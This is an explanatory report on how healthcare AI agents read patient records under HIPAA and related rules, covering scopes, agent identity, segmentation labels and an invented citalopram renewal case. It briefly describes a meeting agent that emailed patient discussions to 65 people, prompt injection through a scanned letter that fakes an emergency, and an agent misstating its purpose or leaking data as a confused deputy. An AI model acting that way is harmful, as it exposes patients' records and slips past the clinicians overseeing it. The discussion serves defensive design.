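# Guardrails, data segmentation and human decision boundaries for AI agents in healthcare

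## What healthcare AI agents do and which privacy rules they meet

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by repeatedly calling software tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. Hospitals, insurers and companies that serve patients use agents to read charts, draft notes, process claims, book appointments and, in a few supervised pilots such as Utah's, renew prescriptions. These tasks give agents access to personal data that is closely regulated under US privacy rules, which federal officials wrote more than twenty years ago with human staff in mind.

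### The loop

Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, describe an agent's cycle as planning, acting, observing, adjusting and repeating until the agent finishes the task, hands it to a person or stops. A developer gives the model a goal and a list of tools, with a short description of what each tool does and what inputs it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a request known as a tool call, for example to fetch a laboratory result or send a prescription. Ordinary software around the model runs the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another request or a final answer. Only the surrounding software accesses databases directly, so a hospital can add a check there that works even when the model has made a bad choice.

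Older medical AI has no such loop. A sepsis alarm takes a fixed set of measurements and returns a risk score, and a documentation tool takes a recording of a visit and returns a draft note. In both cases a person decides what happens next. In Roberts and Kowalczyk's example of a colonoscopy referral, a drafting tool might write the scheduling message, while an agent could find the eligible patient, check the paperwork, contact the patient, offer times, book one and send the preparation instructions, with no person involved unless it flags a problem.

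That example is about what an agent does, but what it reads matters at least as much for privacy. The developer of an agent usually can't list in advance every field it will read, as the developer of a sepsis alarm can, because each result may change the agent's plan. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026), a review of 49 studies, describes agents as alternating between reasoning and tool calls. For example, a low potassium result might lead an agent to look for a heart tracing it had no reason to read before. A short review of clinical agents (Ardic, 2026) treats human supervision as a safeguard for deployment and not as an intrinsic capability, so somebody has to design it.

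### What an agent reads

Agents do most of their reading in the electronic health record (EHR), the system where a hospital or clinic keeps its patients' records. Software exchanges those records through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format and interface. FHIR divides a record into small typed units called resources, with separate types for prescriptions, test results and diagnoses. A program can request, for example, every potassium result for one patient since January. An agent's tool call to an EHR is often a query of this kind. The access token sent with the query has a scope, which lists the record types and operations the token permits.

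Nearly everything an agent retrieves is protected health information (PHI), which is health information that US law protects because it could be linked to a person. The main law is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. Its privacy rule applies to "covered entities", mainly healthcare providers and health insurers, and extends to "business associates", the contractors that handle PHI for them. A company that runs an agent on a hospital's behalf is normally a business associate.

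### Who runs agents in 2026

EHR vendors supply many of these agents. Epic, the largest in US hospitals, offers Emmie for patients, Art for clinicians and Penny for billing staff. Landi (2026) reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* that in October 2026 Epic let these agents, and custom ones that hospitals build, look up information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. Hospitals build the custom agents in Agent Factory, which Epic announced in March. Any staff member can configure an agent there without writing code, according to *The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on AI-written software in health informatics. Oracle Health, a rival vendor, gave its clinical agent the ability to create orders autonomously in February, according to the same paper.

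Other companies sell agents that run on top of the EHR. Abridge is offering more than 300 health systems an agent that reads the chart and supports clinical decisions, according to *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026), though that figure doesn't show how many clinicians use it. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* reports that agents at Ochsner Health continuously review the patient panels of primary care staff.

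Insurers use agents mainly on claims, member questions and prior authorization, the approval an insurer gives before it will pay for a treatment. Cohere Health says it processes more than 12 million authorization requests a year and approves 90% of them automatically. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) cite those figures in *AI agents in clinical practice* but want them independently audited. They also warn that insurers could use the same technology to find more grounds for denial. Humana has a tool that summarizes members' calls and helps staff anticipate what members need, according to EMARKETER's *Agentic AI becomes top 2026 priority for providers, insurers*.

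Agents that deal directly with patients mostly answer the phone. Zocdoc's agent books appointments, and Cedar's handles billing questions. MUSC Health, a South Carolina health system, has a voice agent called Emily that connects to its Epic records. In July 2026, MUSC Health extended Emily to retail and specialty pharmacy work (Pennic, 2026, *MUSC Health Expands Epic-Integrated AI Agent “Emily” to Retail and Specialty Pharmacy*).

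The evidence for these agents is thin. Xu and colleagues graded 29 agents on a four-level scale, from no peer-reviewed evaluation to randomized or similar trials with outcomes that matter to patients. Twenty had no peer-reviewed evaluation, and the other nine had reached only the second level, which covers early tests and simulations. None had reached a prospective study of clinical impact. Prescribing is a particular gap. Vatsal and colleagues, who reviewed studies only up to June 2025, found that about 59% did not implement treatment planning and prescription.

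### How common agents are

Most counts of AI agents come from people with something to sell. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported the most alarming recent figures in October, from a survey of 250 officials in health security and AI strategy conducted for Imprivata, a digital security company. The officials reported that 28% of health organizations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. The survey's headline figure was that 72% of health industry leaders said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. "Tools or agents" would presumably include a doctor pasting text into a chatbot, so the 72% can't be used as a measure of unapproved agents.

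Bettelheim recounts a 2024 case from Ontario in which an Otter meeting agent joined a hospital physicians' meeting through an old recurring calendar invitation. The agent transcribed the discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital.

Microsoft, which sells agents, reports a much lower share in live use. Its *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness*, based on research with The Health Management Academy, found that 3% of the US health system executives surveyed had agents in live workflows, 43% were piloting or testing them, and a third had no plans to explore them in the next year or two. Imprivata's survey found nearly the same share piloting agents but about nine times the share using them live. Some of the gap may be real growth, since Microsoft's figures appeared in January 2026 and Imprivata's nine months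 later. Some of it probably comes from differences in what respondents count as an agent. McKinsey, a consultancy, puts the live share at 19%, but its sample includes health technology firms, the quickest adopters.

The independent counts are better, but they cover AI in general. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), from the federal health IT office and two universities, analyzed 2025 survey answers from 2,203 hospitals. They found that 81% used some AI and 77% used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. Some 73% used it to write notes from recorded visits, 32% had a chatbot for patients and 30% generated prior authorization requests. The survey had no question about agents, and hospitals could do any of these things with or without one. *Healthcare AI Update 2025*, from KLAS Research, a firm that rates health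 software, comes closest to an independent measure of agent use. Of the thousands of AI uses that healthcare leaders described in 2025, a small fraction explicitly mentioned agents, most often to automate contact with patients. Together, these sources suggest that organizations with a live agent were still a minority in 2026, though probably a fast-growing one.

### The minimum necessary rule

The minimum necessary rule is the part of HIPAA that most directly affects what an agent may read. *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), says that a covered entity must take reasonable steps to limit its use of, disclosure of and requests for PHI to the minimum necessary for the intended purpose. "Use" means handling PHI inside the organization, and "disclosure" means releasing it to someone outside.

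The most important of the rule's several exceptions covers disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment and a provider's requests for that purpose. A cardiologist who asks another hospital for a patient's file need not justify each page. The rule still applies to a hospital's internal uses of patient information, even for treatment, although people often say that treatment is exempt.

HHS keeps the minimum necessary standard workable by letting hospitals comply through staff roles. A hospital's policies must identify which persons or classes of persons need PHI for their jobs, which categories of PHI they need, and under what conditions. The policies may give doctors and nurses the entire record as needed if they say so explicitly and explain why that amount is reasonably necessary. HHS's *Minimum Necessary*, a set of answers to common questions, confirms that the hospital then doesn't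 have to justify each use. Standard protocols can cover routine disclosures and requests, such as a recurring type of insurance claim, so only non-routine ones require individual review.

Role-based access is a sensible tradeoff for human staff. Reviewing every time someone opens a chart would bring a ward to a halt, and other things besides the role limit what people read. A nurse with access to the full record opens only the few screens she needs for the task, because she has little time and colleagues might ask why she was reading a neighbor's psychiatric notes.

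An agent that chooses its own queries has the same role without those limits. It can pull ten years of notes in the time a nurse needs to open one, so effort does not limit how much it retrieves. Some of what it retrieves may never appear in its answer (silent access), so the reader cannot tell how far the search went. The purpose can also change during a task. Checking a drug's safety is treatment, but if the agent then sends clinical notes to the insurer to settle coverage, that disclosure is for payment and the treatment exception no longer applies. It is also unclear whether a query that a model has just written for one patient counts as routine. The HHS guidance, last reviewed in 2013, does not address this.

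A hospital could address this with a policy stating that the agent needs the entire record. With a decent justification, that might well satisfy the rule, and there is a serious clinical argument for it, since an agent can't warn about a drug that is missing from the records it sees. But such a policy would let the model determine how much it reads in each case, even though the rule is meant to limit that amount.

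### Seeing, deciding and recording

Anyone who deploys an agent therefore has to settle what it may see, what it may decide, and what record remains afterwards. These are separate questions, since a chart summarizer may see everything and decide nothing, while a renewal agent might see only a medication list and still send prescriptions on its own. Imprivata similarly argues in its survey report that health organizations must define what an agent may do once it has access, in addition to verifying who can get at information. Roberts and Kowalczyk argue that an agent's steps happen faster than anyone can watch, so supervision relies largely on the log. Their argument holds even though they write for the EHR vendors' trade association, whose members sell the logging.

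Data segmentation and network segmentation both limit what an agent can reach. Data segmentation marks and separates parts of a record so that each can have its own access rule. Network segmentation divides a computer network so that a program in one part cannot freely reach the others.

### An invented case: renewing citalopram

In this invented case, a 54-year-old woman writes to her primary care clinic through its patient portal on a Friday afternoon. She wants to renew her citalopram, an antidepressant she has taken for three years at 40 mg a day, and she has three tablets left. The clinic's AI agent for renewal requests reads the message, looks through her chart and prepares a prescription.

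She also receives methadone every morning from an addiction clinic across town, which raised her dose last month. Methadone and citalopram can both lengthen the QT interval, a measure of how long the heart takes to recharge between beats, and a long interval can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. Doctors sometimes prescribe the two together, with monitoring. Stopping citalopram abruptly has risks too, including withdrawal symptoms and a return of the depression, so automatic refusal is not a safe default either.

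The relevant facts are scattered:

- The primary care clinic's EHR holds the citalopram prescription, a potassium result from the spring and a heart tracing (ECG) that is fourteen months old. Its medication list does not include methadone.
- A restricted part of the same EHR holds a letter from the addiction clinic, which the patient agreed to share. The letter names methadone but gives an older dose.
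- The addiction clinic's own EHR has the current dose and a newer ECG. The agent has no connection to it.
- The pharmacy's dispensing history lists citalopram only, because the addiction clinic hands out the methadone itself.

The agent can query the clinic's EHR through FHIR and the pharmacy's history through a separate tool. It can also place a prescription in the electronic prescribing system. The model runs on a vendor's servers, so whatever it reads leaves the clinic's network.

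Several people could help. The patient's regular physician is away until Monday, but a colleague is covering. The clinic's pharmacist leaves at five, and the addiction clinic has a clinician on call over the weekend. The patient also knows about both drugs, but nobody has asked them yet.

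## Giving an agent its own identity and narrow permissions

When the renewal agent in the invented case requests the patient's medications from the EHR, the EHR checks the request against an account's permissions. The clinic could give the agent a shared service account, let it use a clinician's login, or give it its own identity for acting on behalf of a named person. The choice affects how much the agent can access and how much an investigator can work out afterwards.

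### Whose account the agent uses

A service account belongs to software, not a person. Hospitals have long used service accounts to move data between systems, and several programs often share one. An agent with a service account can work at any hour with no clinician logged in. But such accounts often reach every patient's record, and the log shows only the account's name. If a billing program and the renewal agent share an account, nobody can tell from the log which of them opened the methadone letter, or for whom.

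Running an agent under a clinician's login takes the least work because the EHR needs no new configuration. The agent can then do everything the clinician can do, and the log attributes the agent's actions to the clinician. If the agent opened 300 charts on a Friday night, the log would show that the clinician opened them, and she would struggle to prove otherwise.

An agent with its own identity sends requests that identify both itself and the person it is acting for. The EHR can then restrict the agent more tightly than the physician, and the clinic can shut the agent off without locking the physician out. An investigator can see which agent opened a record and on whose behalf, but not why the agent opened it. Under OAuth Token Exchange, a 2020 internet standard, this arrangement is delegation, while using a borrowed login is impersonation because the receiving system can't distinguish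 the software from the person.

Health records have some precedent for delegation. The access request in a Swiss specification, *CH EPR mHealth (R4)*, has fields for the name and ID number of the professional an assistant is acting for. In the US, HIPAA's security rule requires a unique name or number for each user of a system that holds electronic PHI. The rule defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access", which could plausibly cover an agent.

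The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with the US government on cybersecurity, wants every agent to have a unique identity with documented capabilities and boundaries. In its summary of the council's guidance, Imprivata (2026), which sells software for managing such identities, reports that the council also considers an agent with EHR access and excessive permissions equivalent to a compromised insider. Imprivata adds that hospitals should protect an agent's credentials as strictly as those of privileged service accounts.

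Hospitals seem to be some way from giving agents their own identities and narrow permissions. In the Imprivata survey, 35% of organizations ran agents under "delegated clinical identity", 46% combined that with service accounts and 16% used only service accounts (Brinsa, 2026, *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*). These figures don't establish the title's claim, since "delegated clinical identity" could mean a borrowed login or a proper delegation that names both parties. Brinsa also notes that the survey report gives no response rate or questionnaire. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) reports that only 17% of the executives thought existing approaches to identity would suffice without adaptation.

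### How the EHR issues and checks a token

SMART on FHIR is the health-record version of OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program part of their access to another system without handing over a password. HL7, the organization that publishes FHIR, sets out the procedure in HL7's *SMART App Launch*, now at version 2.2.0. Suppose the covering physician opens the citalopram request and starts the agent from the patient's chart:

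1. Some time earlier, the developer registered the agent with the EHR's authorization server, the component that issues tokens. The server gave the agent a client ID, which identifies it in later requests.
2. The EHR passes the agent's software a launch code tied to the physician's session and the open chart.
3. The software asks the authorization server for access. It sends the client ID, the launch code and the scopes it wants.
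4. The server applies the clinic's policy and may ask the physician to approve. If the answer is yes, it returns an authorization code that usually expires within about a minute.
5. The software exchanges that code for an access token and proves that it is the same program that made the request. The reply also gives the patient's ID and the scopes granted, which can differ from the scopes requested, and normally the token's lifetime.
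6. The software attaches the token to each FHIR query. The EHR checks that the token is valid and unexpired, that its scopes cover the query, and that the physician's own permissions allow it.

The software around the model can hold the token throughout, so the model never needs to see it.

This procedure already amounts to delegation, since the client ID identifies the agent and the login identifies the physician. HL7 leaves auditing outside the standard, so whether both are recorded depends on the EHR. The client ID also identifies only the registered software, not which version of the model was running or which task it was doing.

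The last check can affect drug safety. According to HL7, a server may answer a search with the normal success code while leaving out results that the physician isn't allowed to see. An agent that searches for methadone and finds none therefore can't tell whether the patient takes none or the server withheld it. It should report that it found no methadone in the records it could see, not that the patient takes none.

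### Reading a scope

A scope that would let the agent look up the patient's potassium is:

`patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory`

- `patient/` limits access to one patient, here the one whose chart the physician opened. With `user/` the scope would cover every patient the physician can see, and `system/` is for software that runs with no user present.
- `Observation` is the record type. FHIR uses it for laboratory results, vital signs and other measurements.
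- `.rs` lists the operations, in this case reading a known record and searching for records. The other letters are `c` for create, `u` for update and `d` for delete.
- `?category=laboratory` narrows the record type to laboratory results. In HL7's own example, the identifier of the code list that defines "laboratory" comes before the word.

A developer can write `patient/*.rs` instead. The asterisk covers every record type the server offers now and every type it adds later, such as genetic data. HL7 advises against using it just for convenience. The *US Core Implementation Guide*, which adapts FHIR for US health records, also tells developers to request only the records they need.

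Even a careful scope is fairly coarse. The laboratory category includes potassium, but also HIV tests and urine drug screens. The US Core guide warns that a record with several categories is accessible if any one of them matches the scope. Write access is even coarser, because an app that only needs to add blood pressure readings must request `patient/Observation.c`, which lets it add any kind of observation.

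### Roles, attributes and purposes

Hospitals' existing staff roles are easy to administer and explain to an auditor, but they contain no information about the patient or the task at hand.

Attribute-based access adds those facts. A rule might let the renewal agent read a chart only while the patient has an open renewal request and the physician it acts for is on duty. This suits agents much better, but it depends on accurate data. If the on-call schedule is wrong, the rule can lock out the covering physician's agent or let the absent physician's agent keep its access all weekend.

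Purpose-based access depends on the reason for a request, such as treatment or payment. The minimum necessary rule treats the two differently. SMART scopes have no place for a purpose, but a separate HL7 security guide, based on a framework called UDAP, lets a program state one when it requests a token. A stated purpose is only a claim, and if the model fills it in, the model can write "treatment" every time. The software that starts the task should therefore set the purpose, and the model should be unable to change it.

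These methods work best together. The role sets the outer limit on the agent's access, attributes tie that access to a patient and an open task, and the purpose determines which legal rules apply.

### Why the agent should have less than the clinician

A physician's role has to cover everything she might do in a year. It lets her see any patient who walks in, prescribe opioids and correct an allergy list. The renewal agent needs access to only a few types of records, for one patient, for a few minutes. If it has her whole role, a single mistaken step can do anything she could.

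Even an agent with only the permissions its task needs can reveal information its user isn't allowed to see. Suppose a receptionist who may not read laboratory results asks the agent why a renewal is late. If the agent answers using its own permissions, it could tell her about the patient's potassium result. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more authority than its user misuses that authority on the user's behalf.

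The agent should therefore be able to do only what the task requires and the person is allowed to do. When working for the covering physician, the renewal agent could read prescriptions and laboratory results. It could not read the patient's psychotherapy notes, for example, because the task doesn't require them, even though she may read them herself. For the receptionist, it could report only that the request is waiting for review.

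The main objection to narrow permissions is that someone has to define the task's needs in advance, and nobody can list everything the agent will have reason to read. I think the practical answer is to grant access by record type instead of by individual field, and to let the agent request another type when it has a reason. A person or a fixed rule then decides on the request. This slows some cases down, and permissions that are too narrow can hide a dangerous drug from the agent.

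### When permissions end

Permissions should end with the task, as the Ontario case shows. Brinsa reports that the meeting agent joined through the calendar of a physician who had left the hospital fifteen months earlier. Bettelheim reports that Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical and growth officer, suggests credentials that let an agent do a task only for a specified time.

HL7 recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour. That is reasonable for a person clicking through an app, but an agent can read thousands of records in that time. For software that runs without a user, HL7's companion guide recommends five minutes, which should be enough for a renewal.

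Short-lived tokens offer little protection if the agent can keep replacing them. The scope `offline_access` lets a program obtain new tokens after the user has logged off. If the covering physician's session gave the agent that scope on Friday, the agent could use her authority until Monday. The alternative, `online_access`, lets the agent obtain new tokens only while she remains online.

### Separate tools for reading and writing

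An agent can breach privacy by reading the wrong record, or injure someone by sending the wrong prescription. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent design, distinguishes low-risk, read-only queries from actions that are hard to reverse. It recommends separating the part of an agent that plans from the part that executes, and giving the executing part stricter tool permissions.

The inputs a prescription tool accepts affect which errors an agent can make. A general tool for creating prescriptions would take a drug, a dose and a quantity, and the agent could get any of them wrong. The clinic could instead provide a tool that takes only the ID of an existing prescription and saves an unsigned copy for the physician. The agent then can't change 40 mg to 400 mg, because the tool has no field for a dose. The agent could still pick the wrong prescription, so the physician has to check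 the draft.

### Emergency override

Many EHRs let a clinician override access restrictions in an emergency, which hospitals call "breaking the glass". The clinician typically gives a reason, and the EHR opens the record and flags the access for later review. HIPAA's security rule requires hospitals to have some procedure for reaching electronic PHI in an emergency.

People limit their use of the override mainly because they expect to be asked about it afterwards. That deterrent has no obvious equivalent for an agent, which can produce a plausible reason for every request. Prompt injection adds to the danger because a sentence in a scanned letter could make the agent act as if there were an emergency.

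An agent should be able to ask a person to use the override, but there is little reason for it ever to have the override itself. The best argument for giving it the override is speed. If an unconscious patient arrives at 3 a.m., an agent might find the methadone before anyone thinks to look for it. But a clinician is normally present and can use the override in seconds, after which the agent can search that one chart under the clinician's authority. The citalopram case does not come close to justifying an override, because the patient has three tablets left and a covering physician is available.

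### Agents that delegate to other agents

The renewal agent might hand part of its work to another agent, such as one that searches pharmacy records. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that each agent pass on only part of its authority. An agent's effective rights are then the intersection of all the rights along the chain. Suppose the physician may read everything in the chart and prescribe, the renewal agent may read medications and laboratory results, and the pharmacy agent may read medications and bills. The pharmacy agent can then read only medications.

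Current systems don't handle such chains well. Tallam argues that existing policy software typically checks only the most recent caller. OAuth Token Exchange has a similar limit. A token can list every earlier agent in the chain, but under the standard those entries are informational only and can't affect the access decision. Tallam's test implementation enforced shrinking rights in every trial and took a few microseconds per decision. The full design has not yet been tested with live agents.

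Narrowing agents' permissions also doesn't stop information from spreading. If the renewal agent reads the methadone letter and summarizes it in a message to the pharmacy agent, the pharmacy agent receives the methadone information even though it never had permission to open the letter.

### Published standards and proposals

The published SMART App Launch standard treats an AI agent like any other app. The main proposal that would suit agents better is the Argonaut Project's *SMART Permission Tickets* (2026), a draft that its developers hope to bring to HL7 for standardization. A trusted issuer signs a ticket that states whose data the request concerns, who is asking and what the hospital may release. A program presents the ticket to the hospital that holds the data, proves its own identity separately and receives an ordinary access token, without anyone having to log in at that hospital.

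The hospital grants only the access that all five limits allow: the scopes requested, the ticket, the program's registration, the rules for that type of ticket, and the hospital's own policy. In one of the draft's examples, a daughter has authority to read her mother's records until the end of 2026, but the ticket itself lasts an hour. A related proposal covers how canceling a ticket should affect longer-lasting credentials that a hospital has issued based on it.

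Tickets distinguish the program from the person on whose behalf it makes a request, as delegation to an agent requires. But the August 2026 draft lets each hospital or network decide whether AI agents may use tickets.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface between models and tools that Anthropic released in 2024. In a hospital, an MCP server can sit between the agent and the EHR and offer tools such as "list medications", which it turns into FHIR queries. MCP's specification has included optional OAuth-based authorization since March 2025. A June 2025 revision required a server to accept only tokens meant for it, and the specification forbids the server from passing those tokens on to other systems.

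An MCP server needs a separate token for the EHR that names both the agent and the physician. If it uses one service account for every request, the EHR's log shows only that account, even if the MCP server identified both. MCP also has no built-in concept of a patient or a treatment purpose, so those limits have to come from SMART and the EHR. A developer can label an MCP tool as read-only, but the specification treats the label as a hint, so the clinic needs a token without write scopes to prevent writing.

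EHR vendors have no shared equivalent for agents. An opinion piece from Health Samurai, a FHIR software company, argues that vendors are building agent safety into their own products to suit their own liability, and that none of this work gives patients anything they control. This will probably matter more now that Epic's agents can act in other companies' applications, where an identity that only Epic recognizes is of little use.

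### Scopes for the citalopram renewal

For the structured data in the clinic's own EHR, the renewal agent could manage with five scopes, all of them read-only:

- `patient/Patient.r` gives her identity and age. Age matters because the US label sets a lower maximum dose of citalopram for people over 60.
- `patient/MedicationRequest.rs` gives the citalopram prescription and any other prescriptions that might interact with it.
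- `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` gives potassium and magnesium, since low levels of either raise the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm.
- `patient/DiagnosticReport.rs?category=LP29708-2` gives the ECG report, if the clinic files it under cardiology, which is what the code means.
- `patient/Condition.rs?category=problem-list-item` gives known heart and liver disease.

The pharmacy's dispensing history needs its own permission because it is in another system. The only tool that writes anything is the one that saves an unsigned draft. An EHR isn't required to support every filter. Without the cardiology filter, the clinic would have to give the agent access to all diagnostic reports or none.

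These scopes depend on the covering physician having started the agent from the chart. In the invented case, however, a message from the patient started it, with no clinician logged in. For unattended software, SMART normally uses a `system/` scope, and `system/MedicationRequest.rs` can cover every patient in the clinic unless the server's policy narrows it. The simplest remedy is to wait to run the agent until the physician opens the request. Otherwise, the clinic has to add its own software to restrict the agent to one patient.

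The five scopes also miss the methadone, which appears only in the addiction clinic's letter. Adding `patient/DocumentReference.rs` might reach the letter, if its restrictions allowed, but would also open the patient's other letters and notes. Without that scope, the agent has to treat the medication list as possibly incomplete and tell the physician so. I would leave the scope out by default, since the physician can open the letter herself and the patient can be asked what else she takes.

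A scope also can't restrict the agent to questions about this renewal, hide one sensitive field within a record the agent may read, or make a draft depend on a recent ECG. It can't control what happens to the data after the agent reads it, which matters here because the model runs on a vendor's servers. No scope in the clinic's EHR can supply the current methadone dose, because only the addiction clinic has it.

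## Separating the sensitive parts of a patient record

In the citalopram case, a scope can give the renewal agent all of the patient's letters or none of them. Data segmentation is more precise because the clinic labels a letter, a section of a note or a single entry, and software applies a separate rule to each label. The agent could then read a cardiologist's letter but not the one from the addiction clinic. However, the addiction clinic's letter is the only place in the primary care clinic's EHR where methadone appears.

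### Records with stricter rules

The best-known special rules in the US cover addiction treatment and are called Part 2, after their place in the federal regulations (42 CFR Part 2). HHS explains in a fact sheet that fear of discrimination and prosecution deters people from entering treatment, and that confidentiality helps with this. Part 2 applies to "federally assisted" programs, a broad term that, under eCFR's *§ 2.12 Applicability*, includes any program that takes part in Medicare or is federally registered to dispense controlled drugs for addiction treatment. The addiction clinic in the invented case dispenses methadone, so Part 2 almost certainly applies to it.

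Under Part 2's strongest protection, nobody may use the records to investigate or prosecute the patient, or as evidence against her in a civil or administrative case, without her consent or a court order. The restriction binds anyone who obtains the records, including the primary care clinic and its AI vendor.

A 2024 rule made the records much easier to share for care. A patient can now sign a single consent for all future treatment, payment and healthcare operations. A clinic that receives records under that consent can pass them on under ordinary HIPAA rules, except for use in legal proceedings against the patient. Programs have had to comply since February 16, 2026, and a new enforcement program arrived only days before that deadline, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

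HHS also expressly stated that a clinic receiving records under the single consent doesn't have to segregate or segment them. A physician outside the addiction program can also write about the treatment in her own notes without bringing those notes under Part 2. So if the patient signed the single consent, the primary care clinic could have added methadone to its medication list when the letter arrived, and the agent would have found it there. The clinic still has a reason to label the letter, because staff who receive a prosecutor's demand need to know which pages came from a Part 2 program.

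HIPAA generally lets providers use PHI for treatment, payment and operations without asking the patient, but eCFR's *Uses and disclosures to carry out treatment, payment, or health care operations* excludes uses that need a specific authorization, which include most uses of psychotherapy notes. This category covers only a therapist's notes on the conversation in a session, and only if the therapist keeps them separate from the main record. Prescriptions, such as a psychiatrist's order for citalopram, get no extra protection. The 2024 rule created a similar category for addiction counselors' notes, which the single consent doesn't cover.

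State laws that protect patient privacy more strictly than HIPAA remain in force. Illinois, for example, has a confidentiality law for mental health records. California's 2023 Assembly Bill 352 requires many companies that store medical records electronically to be able to separate information on abortion, contraception and gender-affirming care, and block access to it from other states. These state laws have mattered more since June 2025, when a federal court in Texas struck down most of a HIPAA rule on reproductive health records. A hospital near a state border may need two policies for the same kind of record.

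Under Article 8 of the regulation on the European Health Data Space, an EU system for exchanging health records, patients can restrict health professionals' access to any part of their shared record, whatever its subject. They must first be told that this might affect their care. A professional can override the restriction to protect the patient's vital interests, and the patient can see that this happened. Individual countries may also offer a complete opt-out with no emergency override.

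When a patient restricts access to data in their record, clinicians will get no sign of it, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026) by DG SANTE, the European Commission's health department. The right to restrict access takes effect in March 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and in March 2031 for test results, imaging and discharge reports.

### From a label to a decision

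HL7 publishes standard codes for security labels and a guide to applying them, Data Segmentation for Privacy (DS4P). In FHIR, the labels go in the `meta.security` field, which every type of record has. One code gives the level of confidentiality, such as `N` for normal or `R` for restricted. Others identify the sensitive subject, such as `ETH` for substance use, or give handling instructions, such as a ban on sharing the record further without consent. The original version of DS4P, for clinical documents, allows labels on a whole document, a section or an entry. The FHIR version also allows labels on part of a single record.

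Suppose the clinic has labeled the addiction clinic's letter `R` and `ETH`, and the renewal agent asks for the patient's letters:

1. The software that enforces the policy finds the letters that match the query and reads their labels.
2. It looks up who is asking, on whose behalf and for what purpose.
3. It compares these facts with the clinic's policy. The policy might let treating clinicians read restricted substance use records with the patient's consent, but exclude any agent whose model runs outside the clinic.
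4. It releases the letter, redacts the labeled part or withholds the whole letter.
5. If it releases several records together, it gives the bundle the strictest label of any record inside, so that the next system knows how to handle it.

In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) tested software of this kind on 105 synthetic documents, mostly from a clinic, and 24 fictional people who might request them. For most documents, a requester needed both a suitable role and an assignment to the person the document described, so a nurse couldn't open the chart of a patient she wasn't treating. With labels written by hand, the software made all 2,520 decisions as the policy required. This test checked that the software works, but it didn't show whether a real clinic could produce labels that good.

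Hospitals in the US don't seem to use segmentation much. Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025), in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, call it technologically feasible but say it has not received much support. *SDOH Data as Health Care Data*, a paper on the law of social data such as housing and income, reports that commenters urged ONC, the federal health IT office, to require detailed segmentation. ONC declined to adopt new standards and pointed to existing support for privacy and security labels.

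That support consisted partly of two criteria in ONC's voluntary certification program, one for sending documents with security tags and one for receiving them. ONC later proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 criteria, including these two, according to Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*. The two criteria apply to an older document format that ONC regards as largely superseded by FHIR, so the proposal was not necessarily a judgment against security tags. The final rule of October 2026 cut only 14 criteria, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). Certification shows only that a product can handle tags, so a clinic that wants to rely on them has to test whether its own EHR attaches them and whether they remain after a transfer to another system.

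### Missing and wrong labels

Labels work best on structured data. A simple rule can label a diagnosis that has a code for opioid use disorder. Free text is much harder to label. A single paragraph of a primary care note might cover a sore knee, a divorce and a methadone dose. If the clinic restricts the whole note, the agent also loses the information about the knee. If it restricts only the sentence about methadone, someone has to find that sentence and any later notes a clinician pasted it into.

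Labeling years of notes by hand takes too long, so the obvious alternative is to use a language model. Thornton and colleagues had six models, one of them in two configurations, label the same documents. The models described the documents' contents fairly well and chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of them. They were nearly perfect on the most sensitive clinical documents, such as those about mental health or substance use. However, choosing the level was fairly easy because the models were given each document's type, which usually determined its level.

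The models did much worse at listing which roles should have access, matching the hand-written list for 23% to 80% of documents. When the software applied the models' labels to the same 2,520 requests, it granted 9 to 64 that the original policy denied and refused 26 to 100 that the policy allowed. GPT-5.4, which was best at sensitivity levels, was worst at access lists. Its labels led to the fewest wrongful releases but the most wrongful refusals. In a clinic, a wrongful refusal could stop a nurse from opening her own patient's chart.

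Thornton and colleagues also had each model label the same documents five times with identical instructions. Depending on the model, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed from one run to another. Taking a majority vote of the five runs barely helped one model and made another slightly worse. This inconsistency is their most convincing result because it shows that the models are unreliable whichever labels are correct, whereas the accuracy figures depend on one person's view of the right labels.

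Stronger models have appeared since and would probably describe documents better. But the addiction clinic still has to decide whether the covering physician's agent may read its letter, because the letter doesn't contain that information. It makes sense for a model to suggest what a document is about and for a responsible person to decide who may see each kind of document. Thornton and colleagues propose something similar but have not tested it.

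Even describing a record's contents involves judgment. *Context-Aware Classification and Grading of Sensitive Information in Online Conversational Health Data* (2026), which concerns China's five-level scale for health data, argues that a disease should not get the highest level if a doctor only suspected it or ruled it out. That would prevent a lot of information from being hidden needlessly. But a note that rules out HIV still reveals that someone thought a test was worthwhile, and some patients would want to hide that too.

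### Working out what is hidden

A correct label on one record doesn't help if another record reveals the same fact. The EU regulation's recitals mention medication that "could reveal other sensitive issues". Doctors prescribe methadone, for example, for both pain and addiction, but a patient who collects it from a clinic every morning is almost certainly in addiction treatment. A urine test for methadone would reveal the same thing, and the renewal agent's laboratory scope covers that test.

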